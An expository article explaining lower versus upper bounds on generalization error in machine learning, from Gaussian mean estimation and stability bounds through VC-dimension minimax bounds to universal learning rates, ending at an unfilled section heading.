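# Lower bounds on generalization error at a given training-set size, and how they differ from upper bounds

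## What upper and lower bounds say about error

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples and then applies it to new cases. A spam filter, for instance, is fitted to a few thousand emails that people have already sorted, and then sorts new ones. Generalization theory is the study of how the error on new cases depends on the number of examples and the method of fitting. It began with the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970.

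Most theorems in learning theory are upper bounds, which guarantee that an algorithm's error after training on n examples is at most some value. A lower bound shows that the error of one algorithm, or of every algorithm, is at least some value at a given n. Despite their similar form, the two kinds of bound support very different conclusions, and they often concern different quantities with the same name.

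### Risk, gap and excess risk

Examples come independently from one unknown probability distribution. The algorithm takes a training set S of n examples and outputs a model W. A loss function scores a model on a single example, with 0 for a perfect answer and larger numbers for worse ones. In classification, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, set out the standard quantities. The population risk of a model is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody knows the distribution. The training risk, which anybody can compute, is the model's average loss on the n examples it came from. Population risk minus training risk is the generalization gap, a measure of overfitting. Excess risk uses a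 different yardstick: it is the population risk minus the lowest population risk that any allowed model could reach. Rearranging the definition of the gap, and averaging, gives an identity that comes up constantly:

expected population risk = expected training risk + expected gap.

A fitted model's population risk depends on which training examples were drawn. The algorithm risk is the average of that population risk over random training sets of size n. The learning curve is the algorithm risk plotted against n for one fixed distribution. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) note in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that practitioners estimate such curves by training on sets of increasing size from one source and measuring the test error each time.

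Estimating the mean of a Gaussian is one of the few problems where all of these numbers can be calculated exactly. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) uses it as a test case. The examples are numbers Z₁, …, Zₙ from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ². A model is a single number w, its loss on an example z is (w − z)², and the algorithm outputs the sample mean W, which is normal with mean μ and variance σ²/n. A new example is independent of W, so the two variances add, and the expected squared distance between them is σ² + σ²/n. A training example is not independent of W, because it makes up one nth of the average. It pulls W towards itself, which reduces the expected squared distance to σ² − σ²/n. The best possible model is μ, with population risk σ².

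With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the expected training risk is 0.99 and the algorithm risk is 1.01, so the expected gap is 0.02 (in general 2σ²/n). The expected excess risk is 0.01 (in general σ²/n), which *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds* (2022) also derives step by step. These are averages that a single training set would not reveal, because the training risk of one set of 100 numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.14, seven times the expected gap.

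Papers use "generalization error" for different quantities. Xu and Raginsky use it for the gap, and Bu and colleagues use it for the expected gap. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses it for the probability of a wrong label on a new example, which is the population risk, and keeps "generalization gap" as a separate term. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) also uses it for the expected loss, or for a divergence between the true distribution of labels and the predicted one. Other papers mean the excess risk. For the sample mean at n = 100, the gap is 0.02, the population risk is 1.01 and the excess risk is 0.01. If the term means population risk, it is true that the sample mean's generalization error is at least 0.5 but false that it goes to zero as n grows, since the population risk goes to 1. Under the other two meanings,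 the first claim is false and the second is true.

The choice of error measure matters for lower bounds because a lower bound on one quantity need not be a lower bound on another. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the number 5, its expected training risk equals its population risk, so its expected gap is zero. Its excess risk is (5 − μ)², which can be very large. A proof that an algorithm has high excess risk therefore implies nothing, in general, about its gap. However, when losses cannot be negative, the training risk cannot be negative either, so the population risk is at least as large as the gap. Any lower bound on the expected gap is then also a lower bound on the algorithm's expected population risk. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Minimax Excess Risk*, Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and Kasaei (2022) distinguish the gap from the excess risk and note that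 information-theoretic work has mostly been on the gap.

Gap and excess risk are more closely tied for one common family of algorithms, empirical risk minimizers (ERMs), which output a model with the lowest training risk among all the allowed ones. The sample mean is the ERM for squared loss. When several models tie for the lowest training risk, a problem has several ERMs, and they can differ a great deal on new examples. An ERM's training risk is never higher than that of any fixed allowed model, including the best one, and a fixed model's training risk equals its population risk on average. The ERM's expected training risk is therefore at most the lowest achievable population risk (0.99 against 1 in the example). As Xu and Raginsky point out, every upper bound on an ERM's expected gap is therefore also an upper bound on its expected excess risk. It also follows that every lower bound on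 an ERM's expected excess risk is a lower bound on its expected gap.

### Two upper bounds on the gap

An algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter γ, for a given loss, if replacing any one of the n examples in any training set changes the resulting model's loss by at most γ on every possible example. This assumption alone implies that the expected gap is at most γ. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) credits the notion of uniform stability to a 2002 paper by Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff.

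The proof swaps the i-th training example with a fresh example from the same distribution. The swapped training set is exactly as likely as the original, so the model's expected loss on its i-th training example equals the expected loss, on the fresh example, of a model trained on the swapped set. Averaging over i shows that the expected gap equals the average change in loss from replacing one example. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this average stability. Uniform stability replaces the averages with the worst case, so average stability cannot exceed it.

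Much of the work on stability and lower bounds studies stochastic convex optimization, where a model is a vector of d parameters in a bounded set, such as a ball of radius 1. For each example, the loss is a convex function of the parameters, so a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and every local minimum is a global one. The loss is also Lipschitz, meaning that moving the parameters by a distance r changes it by at most a constant times r. The goal is low excess risk from n examples. Theorists like the setting because finding a minimum is computationally easy, so any remaining difficulty comes from the shortage of data. The setting does not describe neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters. Stability is fairly easy to achieve in stochastic convex optimization. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*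 (2024), adding a strongly convex penalty to ERM is enough to give a γ of order 1/√n. A strongly convex penalty is one that curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola.

The other standard bound comes from information theory. The mutual information I(S;W) measures how much the output model reveals about the training set. It is zero if the algorithm ignores its data. Xu and Raginsky assume that the loss of every fixed model is σ-subgaussian, which roughly means that over random examples its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². (For this bound σ² describes the loss, not the data.) Any loss that stays between 0 and 1 qualifies with σ = 1/2. Their theorem is that the expected gap, in absolute value, is at most

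√(2σ² I(S;W) / n).

The argument compares the real pair (S, W) with a decoupled pair, in which the model is trained on an independent training set. Under the decoupled pair, the expected average loss over S equals the expected population risk, so the expected gap is the difference between the expected average loss under the decoupled pair and under the real pair. Mutual information is a kind of distance between the two joint distributions, and a standard inequality uses it to bound this difference by I/λ + λσ²/(2n) for any λ > 0. The σ²/n appears because averaging n independent losses reduces the fluctuations. Minimizing the bound over λ gives the square root.

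If any algorithm picks one of 1,000 classifiers, its output carries at most log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information about the training set. With n = 10,000, the formula then bounds the expected gap by about 0.019. Unlike γ, which depends only on the algorithm and the loss, I(S;W) also depends on the distribution, so in principle it can follow the true gap more closely.

For the sample mean, the upper bound does not track the error at all. The output is a deterministic function of the data with a continuous range of values, so I(S;W) is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound. The theorem's assumption also fails, because the variance of the loss grows without limit as w moves away from μ, so no single σ works for every w. Uniform stability in the strict sense fails too, since replacing one example with another arbitrarily far away can move the mean arbitrarily far.

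Bu and colleagues avoid the infinity by measuring the information the output carries about each training example separately. One example out of 100 has little influence on the mean, so I(W;Zᵢ) is ½ log(n/(n − 1)), or about 0.005. They also weaken the assumption on the loss, which now has to hold only on average over outputs. The resulting bound is finite and valid. For variance 1, it compares with the exact values as follows.

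| n | Expected training risk | Algorithm risk | Expected excess risk | Expected gap | Per-example bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 1.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |

The gap shrinks like 1/n but the bound shrinks only like 1/√n, so the bound gets relatively worse with more data. It is seven times too large at n = 100 and seventy times too large at n = 10,000. In *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) recover the 1/n rate for this problem by changing the assumption. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) addresses how far anyone could improve the stability bound.

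### What a bound can rule out

Suppose a theorem shows that the expected gap of some classifier is at most 0.02. Anyone who accepts the assumptions can add 0.02 to the expected training risk to get an upper bound on the algorithm risk. If the theorem had given 0.9 instead, the true gap might be 0.9, or it might be 0.0001 and the proof crude, so the bound would not show whether the algorithm overfits.

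A lower bound, unlike an upper bound, is more informative when it is larger. If the expected excess risk is proven to be at least 0.3 at n = 1,000, no better analysis can show that it is lower. Getting below 0.3 requires more examples, a different algorithm (if the bound applies to only one algorithm), or an extra assumption about the data. A lower bound of 0.0001 is much less informative, because an excellent algorithm and a useless one could both satisfy it.

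Upper bounds on error are often vacuous, meaning true but too weak to exclude anything, like an error rate of at most 1. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that bounds based on VC dimension, a measure of how rich a class of models is, are vacuous for modern neural networks, because the VC dimension is typically much larger than the number of training examples. They also cite a finding by Nagarajan and Kolter that some common bounds based on the size of a network's weights increase as the training set grows, even though the measured error falls.

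Even a well-behaved algorithm can have a vacuous bound at small n. The γ bound above limits the expected gap. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2026) gives the newest high-probability version, which limits the gap on one particular training set. With losses between 0 and 1, n = 100 and γ = 0.01, the expected gap is at most 0.01. At 95 per cent confidence, the high-probability formula gives about 5.3, although the gap cannot exceed 1. This is because the formula has large constants, not because the algorithm is bad. At n = 10,000, with γ again equal to 1/n, the formula gives 0.13.

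*Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) also criticizes existing upper bounds for leaving out some of the factors that determine the gap, and it derives exact values for one randomized algorithm instead. When no exact value is available, an upper and a lower bound that agree up to constant or logarithmic factors, called matching bounds, are nearly as informative. Matching bounds also determine the sample complexity, the smallest n at which an algorithm reaches a stated error, up to similar factors. The upper bound gives a sufficient number of examples, and the lower bound gives a number below which the algorithm cannot reach that error. For the sample mean with variance 1, these two numbers are equal, and an expected excess risk of 0.001 takes exactly 1,000 examples.

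An algorithm can have a small upper bound on its gap without having learned anything. For the algorithm that always outputs 5, γ = 0 because replacing a training example never changes the output, and I(S;W) = 0 because the output carries no information about the data. Both theorems therefore correctly give an expected gap of zero. Neither theorem gives a lower bound on the population risk, and tightening them would not produce one.

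*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of learning a function on the integers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, from three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. One could fit a straight line, or x³ − 4x² plus a straight line. Each class has 361 functions, including one that matches the data perfectly, so theory based on class size gives both the same assurance about the generalization gap. But if the truth is f(x) = x, the cubic class fits most samples of three or more points badly, and if the truth is the matching cubic, the straight lines fit most such samples badly. A small class controls overfitting, but only an assumption about the data can control the training risk.

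### Three forms of lower bound

The statement "the error is at least ε at training-set size n" is incomplete until it specifies a distribution and either a particular algorithm or all algorithms. A small classification problem shows how much these choices matter. Suppose inputs from a rare category occur with probability p. Outside the category, the correct label is always 0. Inside it, the label is either always 0 or always 1, and a learner can find out which only from the data.

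The most general lower bounds show that every algorithm fails on some distribution. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the training set contains no input from the rare category. The data then look the same whether the category's label is 0 or 1, so whatever an algorithm outputs for the category, its error there averages one half over the two possibilities. Its algorithm risk, averaged over the two distributions, is therefore at least ½p(1 − p)ⁿ, so it must be at least that high on one of them. This bound is largest when p = 1/(n + 1). At n = 100, every possible algorithm therefore has a risk of at least about 0.0018 on at least one of the two distributions.

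Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe this kind of bound, for excess risk, as a zero-sum game in which the designer picks an algorithm and the world then picks a distribution. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the order of play doesn't matter if both sides may randomize. This fits the proof just given, which found a single random choice between two distributions that is bad for every algorithm.

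No algorithm has a guarantee below 0.0018 at n = 100 over this whole family of distributions, and a better guarantee requires an assumption that shrinks the family. The bound does not imply that the learning curve for any one distribution is high, because the p that gives the bound changes with the training-set size, from 1/101 at n = 100 to 1/1,001 at n = 1,000. Bousquet and colleagues' main criticism of the classical theory is that it therefore captures only the upper envelope of all the learning curves. In the rare-category problem, the envelope falls like 1/n, but for any fixed p an ordinary algorithm's curve falls exponentially. With p = 0.1, its error at n = 100 is below three in a million. Bousquet and colleagues use a stricter requirement, in which the distribution is fixed first and the error must then stay above the stated rate for infinitely many n. The rare-category problem does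 not meet that requirement at the rate 1/n.

No positive lower bound on excess risk holds for every algorithm on a single given distribution, because some algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the best model for that distribution. For example, an algorithm that always outputs 5 has zero excess risk when μ = 5. A lower bound must therefore either range over several distributions or restrict the algorithms.

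A second kind of lower bound applies to a single algorithm and shows that it does badly on some distribution. For example, suppose a rule labels the rare category 0 until a training example shows otherwise. If the true label is 1, its algorithm risk is p(1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100 and p = 1/101, this is about 0.0037, twice the lower bound for all algorithms. A rule that instead flips a coin when the training set has no example of the category has a worst-case risk of about 0.0018, which equals that lower bound. A better rule can therefore remove half of the first rule's worst-case error, but no algorithm can guarantee an error below the remaining half.

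A worst-case lower bound for one algorithm limits the guarantees that can be proved for it without further assumptions. It is a reason to switch to another algorithm only if that algorithm has a better upper bound on the same family of distributions. The lower bound implies very little about a particular dataset, because researchers construct the bad distribution to make the algorithm fail, often using a different one for each n, and real data need not resemble it.

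The most specific lower bounds give a minimum error for a particular algorithm on a particular distribution. These instance-wise bounds express the error in terms of the distribution's properties. The relevant property is p for the labelling rule and the variance for the sample mean, whose expected excess risk is exactly σ²/n on every Gaussian. Unlike the two worst-case forms, an instance-wise bound lets a reader who knows the variance forecast the error at n = 100 before collecting any data and calculate how many examples are needed to reach a target error.

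Calculating such a bound requires knowing or estimating p or σ², and for most real distributions the corresponding property is far harder to determine. The algorithm also has to be simple enough for the calculation to be feasible. The result is a lower bound on the algorithm risk, which is an average over training sets, so testing one trained model is not the same as testing the algorithm that produced it. With variance 1, about 8 per cent of training sets of size 100 have a sample mean within 0.01 of μ. The excess risk of those models is at most 0.0001, a hundredth of the average that the formula gives.

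## The limit for every algorithm on a class of given VC dimension

In the rare-category problem, every algorithm had a risk of at least about 0.0018 at n = 100 on one of two distributions, because the training data might not contain the one label in doubt. Most problems leave many labels in doubt at once. In the classical theory, the VC dimension, a property of the allowed models, counts these labels, and the count gives a lower bound on the risk of every algorithm.

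### VC dimension

A class is the set of classifiers that an analyst allows, each of which labels every input 0 or 1. The class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, it contains a classifier that produces those labels. Three inputs can be labelled in eight ways, for example, so a class that shatters them has at least eight classifiers. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

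Threshold classifiers on a line label an input 1 if it is at least some number t, and 0 otherwise. They shatter any single input but no pair, because no threshold gives the smaller input a 1 and the larger one a 0, so V = 1. Straight lines that divide the plane into a 0 side and a 1 side shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so V = 3. (They do not shatter three points in a row, but one shattered set of size three is enough.)

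In the realizable case, the analyst assumes only that the correct labels come from a classifier in the class, or that the class contains classifiers with population risk arbitrarily close to zero. The lowest achievable population risk is then zero, so population risk equals excess risk, and "error" can refer to either. This assumption does not help predict unseen labels within a shattered set. Knowing the labels of ten inputs in a shattered set of eleven gives no information about the eleventh label, because the class contains classifiers that match the ten known labels and assign either label to the remaining input.

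### A lower bound of order V/n

The proof makes most of the shattered inputs so rare that training sets often miss them. In *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, Devroye and Lugosi (1995) take V shattered inputs, assign a small probability p to each of V − 1 of them, and give the remaining probability to the last one. The last input always has the label 0. A fair coin decides the label of each of the others before training begins, so there are 2^(V−1) possible distributions, all realizable.

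If V = 11, n = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the heavy input has probability 0.99, and a typical training set contains about ten examples of light inputs, some of them repeats. Each light input is missing from the training set with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.368, so on average 3.7 of the ten light inputs are missing. As with the rare category, the algorithm labels a missing input wrongly with probability one half, which adds half of 0.001 to the expected error. The total is 10 × 0.001 × 0.368 × ½, or about 0.0018.

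This figure is an average over the 1,024 possible labellings, so every algorithm has an algorithm risk of at least 0.0018 at n = 1,000 on at least one of them. The bound holds even if the algorithm uses random numbers, has unlimited computing time and knows the eleven probabilities in advance, because the argument relies only on the missing labels. An ERM has zero training risk here, so 0.0018 is also a lower bound on its expected generalization gap.

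With p = 1/n, the same calculation gives (V − 1)/(2n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ for any V and n. The last factor is close to 1/e, and the standard form of the theorem rounds it down slightly:

worst-case error ≥ (V − 1)/(2en) × (1 − 1/n), for n ≥ V − 1.

The condition on n keeps the total probability of the light inputs from exceeding 1. Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, credit this bound to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. They compare it with the upper bound of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, who found a prediction rule with an expected error of at most V/n on every realizable distribution.

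For V = 11, these matching bounds differ by a factor of about six. Guaranteeing an expected error of 1 per cent on every realizable distribution therefore requires at least about 180 examples, and 1,100 are enough. Devroye and Lugosi also prove a lower bound on the probability of a large error. With between 15 and (V − 1)/(12ε) examples, some distribution gives an error of ε or more for at least one training set in twenty. For V = 11 and ε = 0.01, this applies up to n = 83.

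When V is infinite, more data does not improve the worst case. For any n, the class shatters some set of 100n inputs. If these inputs are equally likely, every training set misses at least 99 per cent of them, so the expected error averaged over all labellings is at least 0.495. Devroye and Lugosi conclude that no nontrivial guarantee can hold for all distributions. The same calculation applies when V is finite but at least 100n. This matters for neural networks, because Valle-Pérez and Louis reported that their VC dimension is typically much larger than n. A network can still classify photographs well when its worst-case lower bound is close to the error of random guessing, because the bound comes from averaging over all labellings and photographs are not labelled at random.

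### The same distribution with more data

The bound of 0.0018 at n = 1,000 came from a distribution whose light inputs each have probability 0.001. If the distribution stays the same and the training set grows to 10,000, a given light input is missing from the training set with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045. An algorithm that memorizes the labels it has seen and flips a coin for the others then has an expected error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The worst-case bound falls only to about 0.00018, roughly 800 times that error, because it is based on a new distribution whose light inputs each have probability 0.0001.

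The table gives the memorizing algorithm's expected error on three such distributions, each with ten light inputs, next to the worst-case bound for V = 11.

| n | Light inputs of probability 0.01 | Light inputs of probability 0.001 | Light inputs of probability 0.0001 | Worst-case lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0018 | 0.00045 | 0.0018 |
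| 10,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |

As in the rare-category problem, each learning curve (one of the three middle columns) falls exponentially. The worst-case bound follows the upper envelope of these curves, which falls only like 1/n.

Antos and Lugosi show that this happens for every finite class. Fix a distribution, and let ε be the smallest nonzero error among the classifiers in the class. A rule that outputs a classifier with no training errors can output an imperfect one only if some imperfect classifier fits all n examples, which has probability at most the number of classifiers times (1 − ε)ⁿ. Finite classes can have any finite VC dimension, so a large VC dimension does not imply that error falls slowly with n for any single distribution.

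Even when V is infinite, the learning curve can fall exponentially for every fixed distribution in which the correct labels come from a classifier in the class. In Antos and Lugosi's example, each classifier gives the label 1 to finitely many real numbers and 0 to all others. The learning rule gives a 1 only to numbers that appear in the training data with a 1, so it errs only on members of the finite set that are missing from the training data. For a fixed distribution, the chance that any member with positive probability is missing falls exponentially with n. The class still has no worst-case guarantee at any n.

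### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues built a general theory on this reversed order, in which the distribution is chosen first. A class has a universal rate R(n) if a single algorithm has expected error at most C·R(cn) for all n on every realizable distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. They proved that, subject to technical conditions, the best universal rate for every class with at least three classifiers is exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow, so no class has a best rate of 1/n² or 1/√n, for instance. "Arbitrarily slow" means that some algorithm's error goes to zero on every realizable distribution, but for any algorithm and any rate chosen in advance, even 1/log log n, the error falls no faster than that rate on some realizable distribution.

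Finite classes have exponential rates. Thresholds have an exponential rate if the inputs and thresholds are whole numbers, and a rate of 1/n if they are real numbers. Both threshold classes have V = 1, so the VC dimension cannot explain the difference, but a guessing game can. One player names inputs one at a time, the other answers with labels, and the game continues as long as some classifier in the class fits all the answers. On the real line, the first player can always name a point inside the interval that could still contain the threshold, so both answers remain possible and the game never has to end. With whole numbers, once the answer to input 50 is a 1, only the thresholds up to 50 remain, and a few more inputs are enough to identify the threshold.

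Bousquet and colleagues represent every possible course of such a game as a tree of inputs, called a Littlestone tree. The best rate is exponential exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. If it has one, they choose a random path down the tree and give each input half the probability of the one before. A new input then lies deeper than every training example with probability of order 1/n, and at that depth both labels are equally likely. So for every algorithm, some fixed distribution keeps the expected error at or above 1/(32n) for infinitely many n. Rates can be arbitrarily slow when the first player can go on forever naming larger and larger groups of inputs, with every labelling of each group still possible. The class of finite sets of real numbers allows this, because every finite series of answers fits some finite set. Its learning curves fall exponentially only if the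 set of numbers labelled 1 is finite. The realizable case also includes infinite sets that finite sets approximate arbitrarily closely, and on those the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

ERM does not always achieve the best rate. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found that ERM has four possible rates: exponential, 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. Many classifiers may fit the training data perfectly, and these rates apply when ERM picks the worst of them.

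Thresholds on the whole numbers show that ERM can learn more slowly than another algorithm. Suppose that the input k has probability 2^(−k) and that every correct label is 0. An ERM may put its threshold just above the largest training input, and it then mislabels every larger input. A new input exceeds all n training inputs with probability about 0.7/n, so the error falls only like 1/n. A better algorithm labels everything 0 if the training set has no 1s, and otherwise puts the threshold at the smallest training input labeled 1. It makes no errors on this distribution. On any other realizable distribution, it errs only if the training set lacks the smallest input that has positive probability and the label 1, and the probability of this falls exponentially with n. This algorithm is not an ERM, since no threshold in the class labels every whole number 0.

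The logarithm instead arises when the training examples happen to miss a likely input. Consider the class in which each classifier gives a 1 to a single whole number, and suppose again that every correct label is 0. An ERM has to give a 1 to some number it has not seen, and it may pick a likely one. With 200 equally likely inputs and 1,000 examples, there is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one input is missing. An ERM that picks a missing input whenever there is one has an expected error of about 0.0037, nearly four times 1/n. For the logarithm to persist under a fixed distribution, the same thing has to recur at larger n with rarer inputs.

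| Class | V | Best worst-case rate | Best universal rate | Universal rate of the worst ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite class (at least three classifiers) | finite | 1/n | exponential | exponential |
| Thresholds on whole numbers | 1 | 1/n | exponential | 1/n |
| A single whole number labelled 1 | 1 | 1/n | exponential | log(n)/n |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Straight lines in the plane | 3 | 1/n | 1/n | log(n)/n |
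| Finite sets of real numbers labelled 1 | infinite | none | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

### Infinitely many n

The universal lower bounds hold for infinitely many n, which is weaker than it may sound. A short proof that no algorithm can beat an exponential rate, which Bousquet and colleagues take from earlier work by Dale Schuurmans, shows why.

Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, each with probability one half. The label of A is known, but the label of B may be 0 or 1. With probability 2^(−n), all n training examples are A. The new input is B half the time, and whichever label the algorithm then predicts is wrong for one of B's two possible labels. Averaged over both labels, the expected error is at least 2^(−n−2), so for each n at least one of them gives an error that large. That label may change with n, but since there are only two, at least one of them gives an error that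 large for infinitely many n.

An algorithm could label a missing B as 0 when n is even and as 1 when n is odd. If the correct label is 1, its expected error is 2^(−n−1) at every even n and zero at every odd n. This is consistent with the lower bound. A bound that holds for infinitely many n therefore does not give the error at n = 1,000 or at any other particular n.

Antos and Lugosi call this type of result a strong minimax lower bound, meaning that for every algorithm, some fixed distribution keeps the error above the stated level for infinitely many n. They proved such bounds of almost k/(2n) for many geometric classes, where k is roughly the number of parameters. For half-spaces in d dimensions (in the plane, the regions on one side of a straight line), k = d. For neural networks with d inputs and a single hidden layer of m threshold units, k = md. With 50 inputs and 100 hidden units,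 the bound is almost 2,500/n. If n = 100,000 is one of the sizes at which the bound holds for a given algorithm and distribution, the error there is at least about 0.025.

Their proof starts with thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, where the inputs and the threshold are drawn uniformly at random. A new input falls between two neighbouring training inputs, or between a training input and an end of the interval. If the threshold falls in the same gap, the training data don't determine which side of the new input it is on. Averaging over the threshold, the training inputs and the new input gives an expected error of at least 1/(2(n + 2)) for every algorithm. This random choice of threshold is the same for every n, unlike the coin flips on ever rarer inputs.

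That alone does not show that any single threshold has a high error at infinitely many n, because different thresholds could account for the average at different n. Antos and Lugosi rule this out by showing that the part of the error they count is at most about four times its average for every threshold. A small, shifting group of thresholds therefore cannot account for the whole average, and at least one threshold must have an error close to the average at infinitely many n. They also describe a problem where this condition fails, and the average error over random targets is at least of order n^(−5/2) even though the error on each fixed target falls exponentially.

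The question of which classes have strong lower bounds stayed open until Bousquet, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, answered it with a new quantity, the VCL dimension. It is the largest number D for which the guessing game can go on forever with D inputs named at each turn and every labelling of them possible. D is never larger than V. For every algorithm, some distribution keeps the error at or above D/(100n) for infinitely many n. In the other direction, one algorithm has an error of at most

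8D/n + C·e^(−cn)

for every n and every realizable distribution. D depends only on the class, but C and c also depend on the distribution. If D = 0, only the exponential term is left. For half-spaces in d dimensions, D = d. The constants 8 and 1/100 leave a gap of 800 between the bounds, so the theorem is much better at sorting classes than at predicting errors.

Bousquet, Moran and colleagues also restate their result as a guarantee that applies only after a "kick-in time", a training-set size that depends on the distribution. Someone who does not know the distribution cannot tell whether 1,000 examples are enough for the guarantee to apply. Knowing the distribution of inputs would not remove the lower bound, because the bound holds for every algorithm on the same input distribution, with only the labels changing from one algorithm to another.

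Haussler and colleagues published a corollary about the total number of mistakes over the first n predictions, in which they claim that a single target is bad for every n. Antos and Lugosi point out that the proof shows only that each n has a bad target, which may change as n grows.

### Noisy labels, squared loss and prices

The bounds so far cover the case where some classifier in the class is perfect or nearly so. When labels are noisy, even the best classifier makes errors, so the bounds are on excess risk instead. Worst-case lower bounds become much larger, because a learner can no longer tell from one example of an input which label is better for it.

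Suppose ten shattered inputs are equally likely, and for each one a fair coin decides whether the label 1 has probability 0.54 or 0.46. With n = 1,000, each input appears about 100 times. The best algorithm outputs the label seen more often for each input, which is the less probable label about 21 per cent of the time. That mistake raises the error on the input by 0.08, so the expected excess risk is about 0.017, more than nine times the noiseless bound for V = 11. At n = 10,000, the same probabilities give an excess risk of only about 0.0005. The worst case at that size is about 0.005 and has probabilities closer to one half, so here too the worst-case bound is an envelope over distributions that change with n.

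Devroye and Lugosi prove that the worst-case excess risk is of order √(L(V − 1)/n) when n is large enough, where L is the lowest population risk in the class. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* emphasizes that the size of such bounds depends heavily on which distributions are allowed. For the case with no restriction on the noise, it quotes a lower bound of e^(−8)/(2√6) × √((V − 1)/n). For V = 11 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.000007, roughly 1/2,500 of the value calculated directly for ten inputs. The bound has the right dependence on V and n but is far too small to use as a forecast. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016) gives an exact bound for finite n.

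*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, January 2026) extended the universal rates to noisy labels. Finite classes with at least two classifiers keep their exponential rate. Infinite classes with no infinite Littlestone tree have rates just short of exponential, such as e^(−n/log n), but cannot achieve a true exponential rate. For classes that had the rate 1/n without noise, excess risk now falls faster than 1/√n on every distribution, but no single faster rate holds for all distributions. The remaining classes still have arbitrarily slow rates. These lower bounds, too, hold only for infinitely many n.

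For squared loss, the worst-case and universal criteria can favour different algorithms. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, study how to predict as well as the best of M given predictors. Any method that picks a single predictor, including ERM, has a worst-case excess risk of at least order √(log(M)/n), while the best methods achieve log(M)/n by averaging predictors. With M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, these rates are 0.026 and 0.0007, leaving constants aside. Averaging helps because the squared-loss risk of an averaged prediction is lower than the average risk of the individual predictors by exactly the variance of their predictions.

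On any fixed distribution, however, ERM's excess risk falls exponentially, and several well-known averaging methods lose that rate. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that Q-aggregation, an averaging method, achieves both rates for finite M. For countably infinite collections of predictors, they prove that a trade-off between the two rates is unavoidable.

*On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a seller who sets one price for one item after seeing n sample valuations from the buyer's distribution. The error is the expected revenue lost compared with the best price. If the seller knows only that the best possible revenue is finite, the rate can be arbitrarily slow. If some finite price achieves the best revenue, the rate is roughly 1/√n. If the possible valuations are also separate values, such as whole numbers of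 cents, some algorithm achieves an almost exponential rate, but choosing the price that would have earned the most on the sample can fail to approach the best revenue, however large n becomes. Standard worst-case proofs for this problem use distributions on two valuations, and each of those distributions, held fixed, has an exponentially falling learning curve.

### Choosing an algorithm

For V = 11, a better algorithm can improve a guarantee of V/n at most about sixfold. Looking for one is therefore of little use without an assumption about the data, such as a limit on how rare the important inputs are. For thresholds on the whole numbers, however, ERM's universal rate is 1/n and the best possible rate is exponential, so it is worth looking for a better algorithm, which in this case takes one line to describe.

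Neither kind of bound predicts how well a given algorithm will do on a particular dataset. In the problem with ten light inputs, the prediction depends on p, and raising p from 0.0001 to 0.001 at n = 10,000 lowers the expected error about 800-fold. On real data, p has no obvious counterpart, and the constants C and c are unknown. People who need to predict the error usually measure a learning curve. To prove that a particular algorithm, such as gradient descent, does badly, theorists can use how it updates its parameters as well as the labels missing from its training set.

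## Full-batch gradient descent on convex problems

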